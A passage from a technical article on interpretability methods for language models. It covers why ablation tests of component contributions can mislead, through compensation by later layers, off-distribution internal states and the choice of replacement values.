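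Patrawala and colleagues likewise found that, in ordinary runs, a layer's opposition to the layer before it varies roughly linearly with the strength of that layer's contribution. But Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose components whose weights are linked to words about truth. Standing opposition accounts well for the weaker suppression that Gupta and colleagues measured, but it is less clear that it accounts for all backup heads.

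When later layers erase part of a contribution, removing the contribution measures what is left of it, while direct logit attribution measures it before the erasure.

### States the network never met in training

More generally, removing a contribution can produce internal states that no text would produce. The network was not trained on such states, so its behaviour in them may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some apparent self-repair is only a side effect of these states. Grant and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that many common interventions push states outside their natural range.

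An unusual state can be harmless, because later layers may ignore whatever is unusual about it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. They gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could become active after an intervention. They then knew exactly which interventions had produced the expected answer through a pathway the model never normally used.

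The distance between the altered state and natural states was a poor warning sign. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. A better test limited later neurons to the range of activations seen in ordinary runs and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Its AUROCs were 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway drove neurons outside that range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of activations was unusual.

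In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activations outside the normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention, which the researchers had optimised to succeed without using the model's normal signal. The study covered interventions that swap or shift states, but zeroing many components at once may move the network's state further from those that occurred in training.

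Value Zeroing limits both problems by recomputing only one layer. Later layers can't compensate for the removal, and only that layer's own normalisations and feed-forward network receive an altered state. But it can't measure a contribution's effect on the final output.

### What removal tests can establish

These problems also affect comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which test a ranking by removing the top-ranked items or keeping only those. Even a ranking based on single removals can fail, because the tests remove several items together and the effects of single removals don't determine the combined effect. In the running example, ranking by single removals puts a and b first, as ranking by length does, and removing both leaves the direction unchanged. Ranking by projection share puts a and c first, and removing those two gives 1.26.

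Compensation creates a similar bias. A ranking that correctly puts GPT-2 Small's three main name-copying heads first would get a low comprehensiveness score if the test removed only those three, because backup heads would compensate for the loss. The score would rise sharply once the test removed the backup heads too, although they matter much less in the intact model. Comparisons between models are also risky, because removing the same contribution can cause no loss in a small model and a large loss in a bigger one.

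The choice of replacement can favour one measure over another. For example, finding a long constant contribution improves a measure's score under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The number of items removed also matters. Wang and colleagues reported the effect of zeroing five neurons per layer because zeroing ten or more severely damaged the model's output in general, so the test could no longer show whether they had found neurons specific to programming.

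Removal is still the right test for finding what a model can do without, such as heads that can be deleted. For other questions, a ranking has stronger support if it does well with several replacements for the removed contributions and with removed sets of several sizes. Researchers can also prevent compensation by holding all later components and the normalisation divisor at their original values. But zero ablation then changes a word's score by exactly the contribution's projection onto that word's reading direction, so it is no longer an independent check on the projection.
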